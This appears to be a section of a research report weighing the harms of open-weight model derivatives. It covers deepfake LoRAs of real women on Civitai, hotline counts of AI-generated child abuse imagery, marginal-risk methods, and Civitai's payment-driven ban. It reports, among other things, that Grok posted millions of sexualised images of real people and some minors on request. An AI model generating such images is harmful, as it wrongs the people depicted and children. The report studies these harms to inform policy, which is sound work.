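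The other explanation is that such cases exist but go undetected. Text carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, and a model run at home leaves no company records to check. Investigators learned about The Gentlemen from a leak and about GPT-4chan from a YouTube video, and ordinary fraud is unlikely to be exposed in either way.

How reassuring the empty record is depends on how often real cases come to light. If investigators trace one case in ten, there are unlikely to have been more than about 30, since they found none. If they trace one in 1,000, which seems closer to the truth for a fraudster working at home, there could have been 3,000 scams and they would still have had a one in twenty chance of finding none.

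## What hotlines and platform studies show about sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Fake sexual images leave much better evidence than scam letters. The victim is recognisable in the picture, hotlines collect and assess reports, and people who make a model of someone's face often put that person's name in the title. The case that derivatives harm outsiders is therefore stronger here than for fraud or abusive text, although one of the most widely quoted figures measures something else.

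### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count of deepfake models, which produce realistic fake images of a real person. The study covered Civitai, a popular host for image models, where uploaders can tag a file "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had the tag, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four fifths were LoRAs. Users uploaded the first in November 2022, the month the site opened, and almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

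Many of the people depicted were not very famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and hundreds more had tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok. One target had fewer than 10,000 followers.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of the models people used for abuse and how many for parody or fan art. The tags are also inconclusive. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai at the time banned sexual images of real people from its pages while still allowing models of them. It has since tightened its rules.

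Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depict women, one a man, and two mixed groups. Most of the targets are actresses and musicians, 14 perform in adult films, and 13 are internet personalities. Apart from the two groups, none is a politician. If people mainly wanted these models for satire, one would expect many of the targets to be politicians or men.

Hawkins and colleagues then labelled a smaller set by hand. They took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open-weight image model, and left out those that hardly anyone used. About 2,080 of them depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. The researchers judged gender from names, which is imprecise, but not nearly enough to explain so large a majority.

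This sample is a rough check on the worked example's assumption that 20 derivatives in 1,000 do nearly all the harm. Models of real people made up 13.6% of the sample. Only 257 models, or 1.7%, also had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because the person depicted works in adult films. The 1.7% excludes models whose makers hide their purpose, while the 13.6% includes innocent fan art. Neither figure counts general image models that people use for abuse. Still, most models in the sample were not made to target anyone, and a host can find many of those that were by reading their titles. Removing them would also do little to limit experiments with AI values, since reproducing an actress's face doesn't test any view about how an AI model should behave.

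Prolific uploaders are a better target for hosts than popular models. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models account for less than 10% of the downloads, so removing only those would leave most of the use untouched. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model, the half who had uploaded more than one were responsible for 96% of the total, and one person had uploaded 975. Banning the prolific uploaders would cut off most of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

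The makers of all these models received about $1,500 in tips from Civitai users, or roughly four cents per model, so tips probably motivated few of them.

Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research, and Google sells access to a closed image model that competes with the open ones. But the counts come from public data, so anyone who doubts them can repeat them.

### Requests with a price

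Civitai also ran "bounties", in which a user described what they wanted and offered payment for the best entry. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected all 4,847 publicly available requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly half were for sexual content, most of it not involving real people. Depictions of real people accounted for 323 requests (6.7%), including 289 of women and 31 of men. Of these 323 requests, 24 were openly sexual, and 23 of those were for depictions of women.

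The count of twenty-four is probably too low. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to pick out requests about real people, then checked its choices by hand. Because GPT models refused to process the most explicit images, they gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had rated as sexual. It could easily have missed a request that identified a woman only by her photographs.

The other 299 requests are not necessarily harmless. Most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA rather than a finished picture, and someone who receives a LoRA of a woman through a "safe for work" request can still use it privately to make sexual images of her.

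GPT's refusals also lend modest support to the case for permissive models, since people who study or moderate abuse need software that will process abusive material. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future researchers consider running models on their own machines, partly because sending pictures of identifiable people to an outside company raises privacy problems.

The only evidence of consent was the requester's word, which nobody could check. Three requesters said they wanted images of themselves. A fourth said the woman in the example pictures was his wife, after other users questioned the ethics of his request. Civitai displayed a notice telling the person depicted how to request removal, but it appeared on only 58% of the sexual requests, compared with 86% of the others. The notice also can't help a woman who doesn't know the page exists.

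The bounties worked fairly well as a way to discover what users wanted. Requesters awarded a prize in 84% of cases, paying an average of about $6 for sexual content and slightly less for other content. Like download counts, these prices don't measure the harm to the women depicted.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

Hotlines count images rather than models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view suspected CSAM so that they can get it taken down. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Girls appeared in 97% of the images for which analysts recorded sex. AI material is still a small share of what the analysts handle.

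The growth rate depends heavily on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the rise in images and videos at 14%. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many images. The 14% figure can be used to estimate the 2024 totals and the change in the number of still images.

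| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | about −35% |

The number of still images fell by about a third in the same year that videos rose by 26,385%, from almost none to thousands. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each quote an accurate figure to support their case. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* links the video figure to open video models becoming much more widely available during 2025, but adds that the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. One large find can change a year's figure. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

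Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

Still images then rebounded. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 in six months. Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 4,512 for all of 2025, slightly below the figure implied by the annual total. The six-month count was therefore 40% higher than the count for the whole previous year. The increase looks a little larger than it otherwise would because 2025 was a low year for still images, but the monthly pace was still about 80% higher than in 2024.

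These counts show that one hotline is receiving more material and that more of it is video. None of them separates images by the model that produced them, so they can't show how much of the material would exist without open weights.

### Why 1.5 million reports is the wrong number

US companies must report suspected child abuse on their services to the CyberTipline, the American equivalent of the IWF's hotline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people have taken the 2025 figure to mean that AI-made abuse imagery surged.

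According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, most of the reports, more than 1.1 million, came from Amazon AI Services, which had been scanning the data it used to train its own models. Those reports contained no information about an offender or victim that police could act on.

In the January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the misunderstanding to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form, which companies ticked for very different reasons. Some had found AI-made images, while others had caught users asking for them. Amazon ticked it when a file in its training data matched a digital fingerprint of known abuse material. These matches accounted for 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

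Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It also said it had set the matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false. Many of the reports therefore involved no abuse image at all. By then the New York Times had run a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, and a Senate press release had cited the article in support of a bill. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports with almost no detail and NCMEC for a form that gave no way to distinguish such different cases.

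NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since broken the total down. Each figure in the table is a minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no written request | 145,000 |
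| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

NCMEC adds together the three middle rows about users and reports 182,000 cases of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. This figure is far more useful than the headline 1.5 million, but about 80% of it comes from the vaguest of the three categories. About 7,000 reports clearly concern finished AI material, less than 0.5% of the headline figure.

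Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files flagged only about 11,000. The figure of 7,000 therefore doesn't capture the full size of the problem. Although companies reported far too many AI cases in one sense, they flagged far too few AI-generated files.

Even a perfect version of this count would be of limited use for studying open-weight derivatives. Companies filed more than 99% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, describing what they had found on their own services. A person who runs a model at home appears in the data only after uploading something, so the AI figures mostly reflect how closely online services watch their users.

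In October 2026, nine months after the correction in Pfefferkorn's letter, Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026) still presented the 1.5 million as instances of AI-generated abuse material.

### Which models offenders choose

Offenders' forums provide direct evidence about derivative models. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 models available there. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors and young influencers. Popular threads for sharing models on such forums had tens of thousands of views.

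Members of these communities advise each other not to use models that run on a company's servers, such as Grok's image generator, because they worry that the company keeps records that could identify them. Some forums ban people who use such models. IWF concludes that open models running on offenders' own machines remain their "tool of choice".

A request for child abuse material is plainly criminal, and a company that recognises one has to report it. Hughes and colleagues found that fraudsters' requests, by contrast, often look innocent enough for ChatGPT to answer. An open-weight model without safeguards therefore helps people seeking child abuse material much more than it helps fraudsters.

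However, IWF's evidence comes from the offenders who care most about anonymity. People who use a phone app or ask a chatbot don't need to join such a forum. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of attempts on companies' own services show that many people are less careful, and a forum's ban on using hosted models suggests that some of its members had tried them.

The most quoted estimate of the number of models involved comes from a Bloomberg feature of October 2026. Tangermann reports that Rebecca Portnoff, a specialist in AI and child safety, told Bloomberg that people were using more than 500 open models to make CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years before. Portnoff is well placed to know, but the figure comes without a definition of what counts as a model. If it includes LoRAs, it is probably much too low, since a single forum had 202 models. If it covers only complete models, it may include general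 models that offenders have misused as well as ones built for abuse. Some of the growth could also come from more thorough searching.

On any of these readings, the number is small compared with the tens of thousands of derivatives on public hosts. But the 500 are not on public hosts, so their small number is not encouraging for containment. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai that its maker had designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. The worst models circulate on hidden forums and encrypted networks, where Hugging Face and Civitai can't delete them. Public hosts can at most remove the general models that offenders build on.

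### Harm to the people depicted

In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) reject claims that such material is harmless because no child was present, or even useful because it might divert offenders from real children. They warn that calling it harmless obscures real risks and may make companies and authorities slower to respond.

The first claim is often false. Offenders have trained models on photographs of real abuse, so a "synthetic" image may depict a living person. IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and people have shared free LoRAs trained on those pictures. IWF's analysts say they can sometimes tell an image is artificial only because they recognise the child and know that the event never took place.

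Survivors describe this as a continuation of the original abuse. One, whom The Guardian called Megan, fears that altered images could make it seem that she was not harmed. Mara Wilson, a former child film actor whose likeness people have used in this way, called it "losing control of one's own narrative".

Most measurements of the harm predate AI-generated images. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been photographed said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. The IWF argues that AI images have the same effect. This is plausible for recognition, because a stranger who has seen a realistic fake will not know it is fake. But the survey covered people who had been physically abused, and no comparable figures seem to exist for people who appear only in fakes.

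The claim about diversion is harder to test because a trial would be unethical. IWF says there is no evidence for it, and cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who had viewed abuse material. Of these, 44% said that viewing had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the respondents were volunteers, the survey wasn't about AI images, and people already inclined to approach children may also be more inclined to view such material. The survey doesn't support presenting these models as a public health measure, though it doesn't prove that viewing causes abuse either.

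Many victims are schoolchildren. Fortune (2026) reports that a child's picture on a football team's web page is now enough to make a sexual deepfake, and that some perpetrators are classmates who don't fully understand what they are doing. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys. In South Korea in 2024, people shared thousands of fake images through groups covering more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

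Much of this abuse between classmates involves "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The accounts of these cases don't identify the models behind the apps, so it isn't clear how many victims were harmed using open-weight derivatives. With these apps, an offender can do serious damage without downloading a model or having any interest in AI.

Report Remove, a service run by IWF and the charity Childline, lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The monthly rate roughly doubled, though the figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board, notes that analysts had confirmed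 268 such reports as involving child sexual abuse material by the end of June.

In the United States, NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. It has also seen blackmailers fake explicit images of children who had refused to send real ones, so telling children never to share such pictures does not protect them from this.

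Fake images also harm people who don't appear in them. Investigators have to work out whether an unfamiliar picture shows a real child who needs rescuing, so pictures of children who don't exist leave them less time to help real victims. Young people also live with the fear of being targeted. IWF cites a 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre in which 60% of young people worried that someone would use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them.

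IWF also published a poll in which 82% of British adults said the government should make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. It is one of the few records of what people outside the market think of these models. The poll is less useful because "uncensored" covers both a model that generates abuse imagery and a chatbot that will discuss Tiananmen Square, and respondents may well object only to the first.

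There is much less data on adult women, who are the main targets of the models on Civitai. The hotlines described here deal with children, and no equivalent organization counts fake images of adults. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report that one deepfake pornography site received up to 17 million visits a month, which shows that such images have an audience but not how many women they depict. If only one in a hundred downloads of the "Celebrity" models led to a sexual image, that would still be about 149,000 downloads, each of which could produce any number of images.

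Most of those pictures would probably stay on the computer where someone made them, and the woman would never find out. This case is difficult to include in a cost-benefit calculation because it is hard to say what she has lost. On the rights view she has still been wronged, so people who hold it will regard every hotline figure as an undercount, however carefully analysts compile it.

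## How the harm compares with that from closed models

Some of the harm people do with permissive derivatives would have happened anyway. A fraudster can write to victims with ChatGPT or no model, and people were making fake nudes in Photoshop long before image models existed. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older tools make possible.

This could reverse the result of the worked example, in which twenty derivatives did 400 units of harm each and the whole market's total was −3,980. If half of the harm from those twenty would have happened without them, they add only 200 units each, and the total becomes +20 even if none are removed. But the same discount applies to benefits, because a novelist who could have used an ordinary model gains only what the fine-tune adds. If half of all the benefit and half of all the harm would have occurred anyway,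 the total is still negative, at −1,990.

### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to estimate the marginal risk of open models. It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
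4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps of their method for assessing added risk and found six of them incomplete. None of the six shows on its own that open models have increased the risk to society, though this doesn't make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can get around its safeguards too. They say their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit.

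### Scam text

Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing (deceptive emails personalised to the recipient) describes a clear threat, in which a low-skilled fraudster plans the scam and has a model write the emails. Fraudsters ran such scams before language models existed, and email services and operating systems already filter the messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence in the paper that open models help anyone get past those filters.

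Later evidence supports this, since members of cybercrime forums mostly used mainstream chatbots. Writing is also a small part of running a scam or disinformation campaign. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about disinformation, where maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators probably takes more resources than producing the content. Scammers likewise need accounts, victims and a way to collect the money.

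The marginal risk for scam text is probably low, but it isn't zero. Closed models' refusals slow down scammers who work at scale, and email filters can't catch romance scams in private chats. The estimate assumes that closed models will keep answering these requests. If their developers learned to recognise a scam from the pattern of a customer's requests, fraudsters would have more reason to switch to permissive fine-tunes, and the marginal risk would rise.

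### Sexual images

Here the typical offender is an individual, or a group on a platform such as Telegram, who wants sexual pictures of someone they know or of a public figure. The risk was already substantial. By 2020 a Telegram bot using older face-swapping methods had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Existing defences are weak. The nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, but it can't do this for newly generated images that haven't yet been identified.

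Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case. People can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, a user with no skill can make the pictures. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop the models from spreading. Even if every future model had perfect safeguards, people could go on misusing the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues do think a crackdown on models tailored to produce such images is feasible and justified.

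The evidence was more complete for child abuse material, where a 2023 study by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff was the only one of the seven to cover all six steps. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined, and that offenders had made most of these images with versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. The 1% figure is from the early days of the technology, and the hotline counts have grown a lot since.

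The two answers differ mainly because the harm happens at different points. A scam letter injures nobody until a victim believes it and pays, so banks, email filters and relatives have a chance to intervene. A fake sexual image wrongs the person in it as soon as someone makes it, so anything that makes these images easier to produce adds directly to the harm. Refusals also do more good against fake sexual images, because a request to undress a woman in a photograph is much easier to recognise than a fraudster's request for a flirtatious message.

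These are estimates for open models as a group. A permissive derivative adds only what its parent couldn't already do. For text that may be very little, since a base model such as Mistral 7B has no refusals to remove. A LoRA of a particular woman's face adds much more, because the parent model may not have been trained on any images of her.

### Grok

Developers of closed image models don't always use the control they have, though the case against open models depends on their doing so. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real people, often to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly.

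*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Two campaigning research groups also made counts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives sample figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and AI Forensics published its count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

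| Who counted | Images examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in total |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total; 101 appeared to show children, or about 23,000 in total |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

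All three relied on AI models to classify the images. CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised, and according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Its figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of victims, as some users will have altered pictures of themselves and others will have altered pictures of the same celebrity many times.

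The estimate for children is less certain. It rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. CCDH also did not show that every image met a legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

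On the cautious assumption that one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed to it, Grok posted 180,000 such images in nine days. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. These figures compare volume, not severity, since the forum hosted sexual videos and many of the Grok images were bikini pictures. But Grok also posted its pictures in public, sometimes where the woman herself saw them, whereas a person who makes an image with a downloaded model still has to find an audience for it.

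### What an operator can do

Grok's operator was able to change the product. On 8 January X restricted image generation on Grok's public account to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. The following week X announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then stopped fulfilling most requests for bikinis, but it still generated images of women in leotards, and its app and website continued to generate sexual content in private.

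Musk could have used his control over the feature more forcefully. Lawfare objected that he charged for it instead of taking it offline until it was safe. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even so, no one could have reduced the use of a LoRA to a comparable degree once people had downloaded it.

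Regulators also knew whom to contact. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It then said that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because British online safety law mostly doesn't cover what a chatbot makes for a single user. The European Commission opened its own inquiry on 26 January, which Vergnolle described as still unresolved in December. She found that none of the three annual reports X had filed on the risks of its service mentioned Grok.

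In November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July the company behind Grok also sued a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child abuse material. This was the first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

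These actions are slow and may not help victims. But each one depended on a known operator or a user with an account, and neither exists when someone runs a derivative model on their own laptop.

How much harm an open image model adds depends on what closed products already allow. As long as a popular closed product like Grok undresses people in images on request, a permissive open model adds little for a casual abuser, who already has an easier tool. Once the product's owner tightens the rules, some of those users will look elsewhere, and the open model's marginal risk will rise even though the model hasn't changed. Permissive derivatives therefore limit how much harm a closed company can prevent by tightening its own rules.

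### Whether child abuse material is the one clear exception

A defender of open weights could accept all this and still argue that closed models are clearly safer only for child abuse material. There is good reason to treat it as an exception, because the offenders who care most about anonymity avoid hosted models.

However, closed models are clearly safer only if their operators try to prevent abuse. Besides the images that CCDH found on X, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* says the Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The comparison still favours closed models because an operator can fix such a failure and report the user, but keeping the weights closed doesn't guarantee that the operator will do either.

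There also seems to be little reason to make child abuse material the only exception, since sexual images of adults made without their consent share most of its features. A closed model can usually recognise the request, the person shown is wronged as soon as someone makes the image, and a LoRA of a particular woman can't be recalled. The difference is legal, in that companies have a weaker duty to look for such images.

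### What a comparison on release day misses

Developers usually estimate marginal risk once, just before they release a model. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than those already available. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such a comparison rests on "a moving target". Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

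*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection further. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models. It recommends stricter limits on open releases than on closed ones, even though Z.AI has an interest in rules that developers can accept.

After an open-weight model is released, other people go on changing it and sharing the results. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves on the day of release. They would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk remained acceptable for later "uncensored" versions too. For riskier models, they suggest options such as access for vetted users. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, which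 it gave to selected security partners first and published in full only after safety evaluations.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the risk from those before it, and each developer reasonably calls that negligible. After ten releases the risk has risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no model looked dangerous compared with those before it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend. The baseline risk can also fall, because defenders use open models too, so the added harm depends on whether attackers or defenders improve faster.

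The framework is poorly suited to sexual images because it focuses on models near the frontier, and those well below it get only light checks. That focus makes sense for cyberattacks, where having the best model matters, but an image model that is years out of date can still produce a convincing fake nude.

Cost also changes after release. If a scam message earns one cent on average, nobody sends it at a cost of two cents, but sending millions becomes profitable once the cost falls below one cent. Open models add to this harm only if they are cheaper than closed ones, and at present they often are. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists an open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index of ability, at 30% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but vendors' prices are easy to check.

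### How far open models lag

The gap in ability between open and closed models was a matter of months throughout 2026. Its exact size depends on the test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking skills.

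| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking, recent models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

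The gap between closed and open models is roughly how long a closed company's safeguards can keep a new ability from people the company would refuse. Once an open model can do the same work, makers of derivatives can start removing its refusals. For hacking, a delay of four to seven months may give defenders time to use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses first. The delay makes little difference for scam letters, since older models already write them well enough.

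Raschka's figures understate the delay for someone working at home. As Tse and colleagues point out, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so well-resourced groups account for most of their misuse at first. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. All the measures in the table cover language models and not image generators, which account for most of the well-documented harm.

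## What happened when hosts, payment firms and screening tools intervened

The biggest attempt so far to remove harmful derivatives was in 2025, when the image-model host Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models made to depict real people. It did so largely because it was losing the ability to take card payments.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's users buy a currency called Buzz to spend on generating images on the site, so the company depends on card payment processors. Civitai (2025) wrote in October 2025 that payment processors had told it in January to either remove all sexual content or stop taking payments.

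Civitai tightened its content rules in stages under pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it first banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped users from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. It lost its card processor anyway, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. The day before the cutoff, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but the deadline came from "specialist payment partners", who would continue talks only if Civitai completed the removals that week.

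The ban protected the people depicted better than removing all sexual content, as the processors originally demanded, would have. That would have deleted a lot of fictional material that harms nobody, while leaving up "safe for work" LoRAs of actresses that anyone could use at home to make sexual images. It would also have affected most of the site. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 80% of the images users posted in December 2024 had a rating above "safe for all ages", up from 41% in January 2023. Civitai's earlier rule against sexual images of real people had also worked poorly, as the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected show.

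Wagner and Cetinic's data, which run to January 2025, include 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-ons on Civitai that reproduce a real person. These made up 15% of all add-ons on the site, and the researchers could identify 8,243 of the people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000. New uploads probably explain most of the difference. Users added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, and at that pace the total would have reached about 46,000 by late May 2025.

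The ban covered models of particular people but not general tools for undressing anyone. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's data, with about 363,000 downloads, had a title that referred to "nudifying". The ban as announced didn't apply to it because it depicted nobody in particular.

### What reappeared elsewhere

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them. This was fair to people whose work was lawful, but it also helped volunteers who wanted to preserve everything. The volunteers had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first hinted at changes. Hundreds of them later collected deleted models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

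404 Media found more than 5,000 of the models there. The uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model", and users could look up which file was which on a separate website. Hawkins and colleagues had found models of real people on public hosts by reading the models' names, but that doesn't work on files like these. The reporter instead used a list from Wagner and Cetinic of the deleted models' digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the files.

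Hugging Face could use the same list to find exact copies automatically. This would take very little effort, but it would miss altered files. Hugging Face would also be applying Civitai's rules. For example, two of the re-uploaded models depict Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire.

The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those deleted. The share that survived is certainly higher, since the reporter checked only one host and people also share files privately. When Civitai announced the ban, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) predicted that it would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least for a time. In the worked example, removal was no longer worthwhile once about half of the use moved elsewhere. A tenth is well below half, but it measures files rather than use, and archivists may have saved the most popular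 models first. Copies that people had already downloaded from Civitai also still work.

Many creators moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models too in July 2025, also citing pressure from payment firms. Payment firms can therefore press one commercial site after another to restrict the same type of content, while a host can restrict it only on its own site. They have much less power over volunteers who give files away.

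Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer women were targeted after Civitai's ban. Measuring this would be hard because Grok posted millions of sexualised images seven months later, which would hide any effect of the ban on the total. The ban probably made the most difference to people who would have searched Civitai for an actress's name and don't know that an archive exists. Some of them will have used a nudify app instead.

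### Lawful work lost in the ban

Civitai applied the ban to every depiction of a real person, whatever the rating. Its example was fan art of Indiana Jones, which was banned because Harrison Ford played him. It also removed models that people had made of their own faces. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of these models to return.

Nobody has counted how many of the deleted models people used only for lawful purposes. Political satire was probably a small part of the lawful use, since the most popular models hardly ever depicted politicians. Fan artists lost more than satirists did, and the deletions had almost no effect on experiments with AI values.

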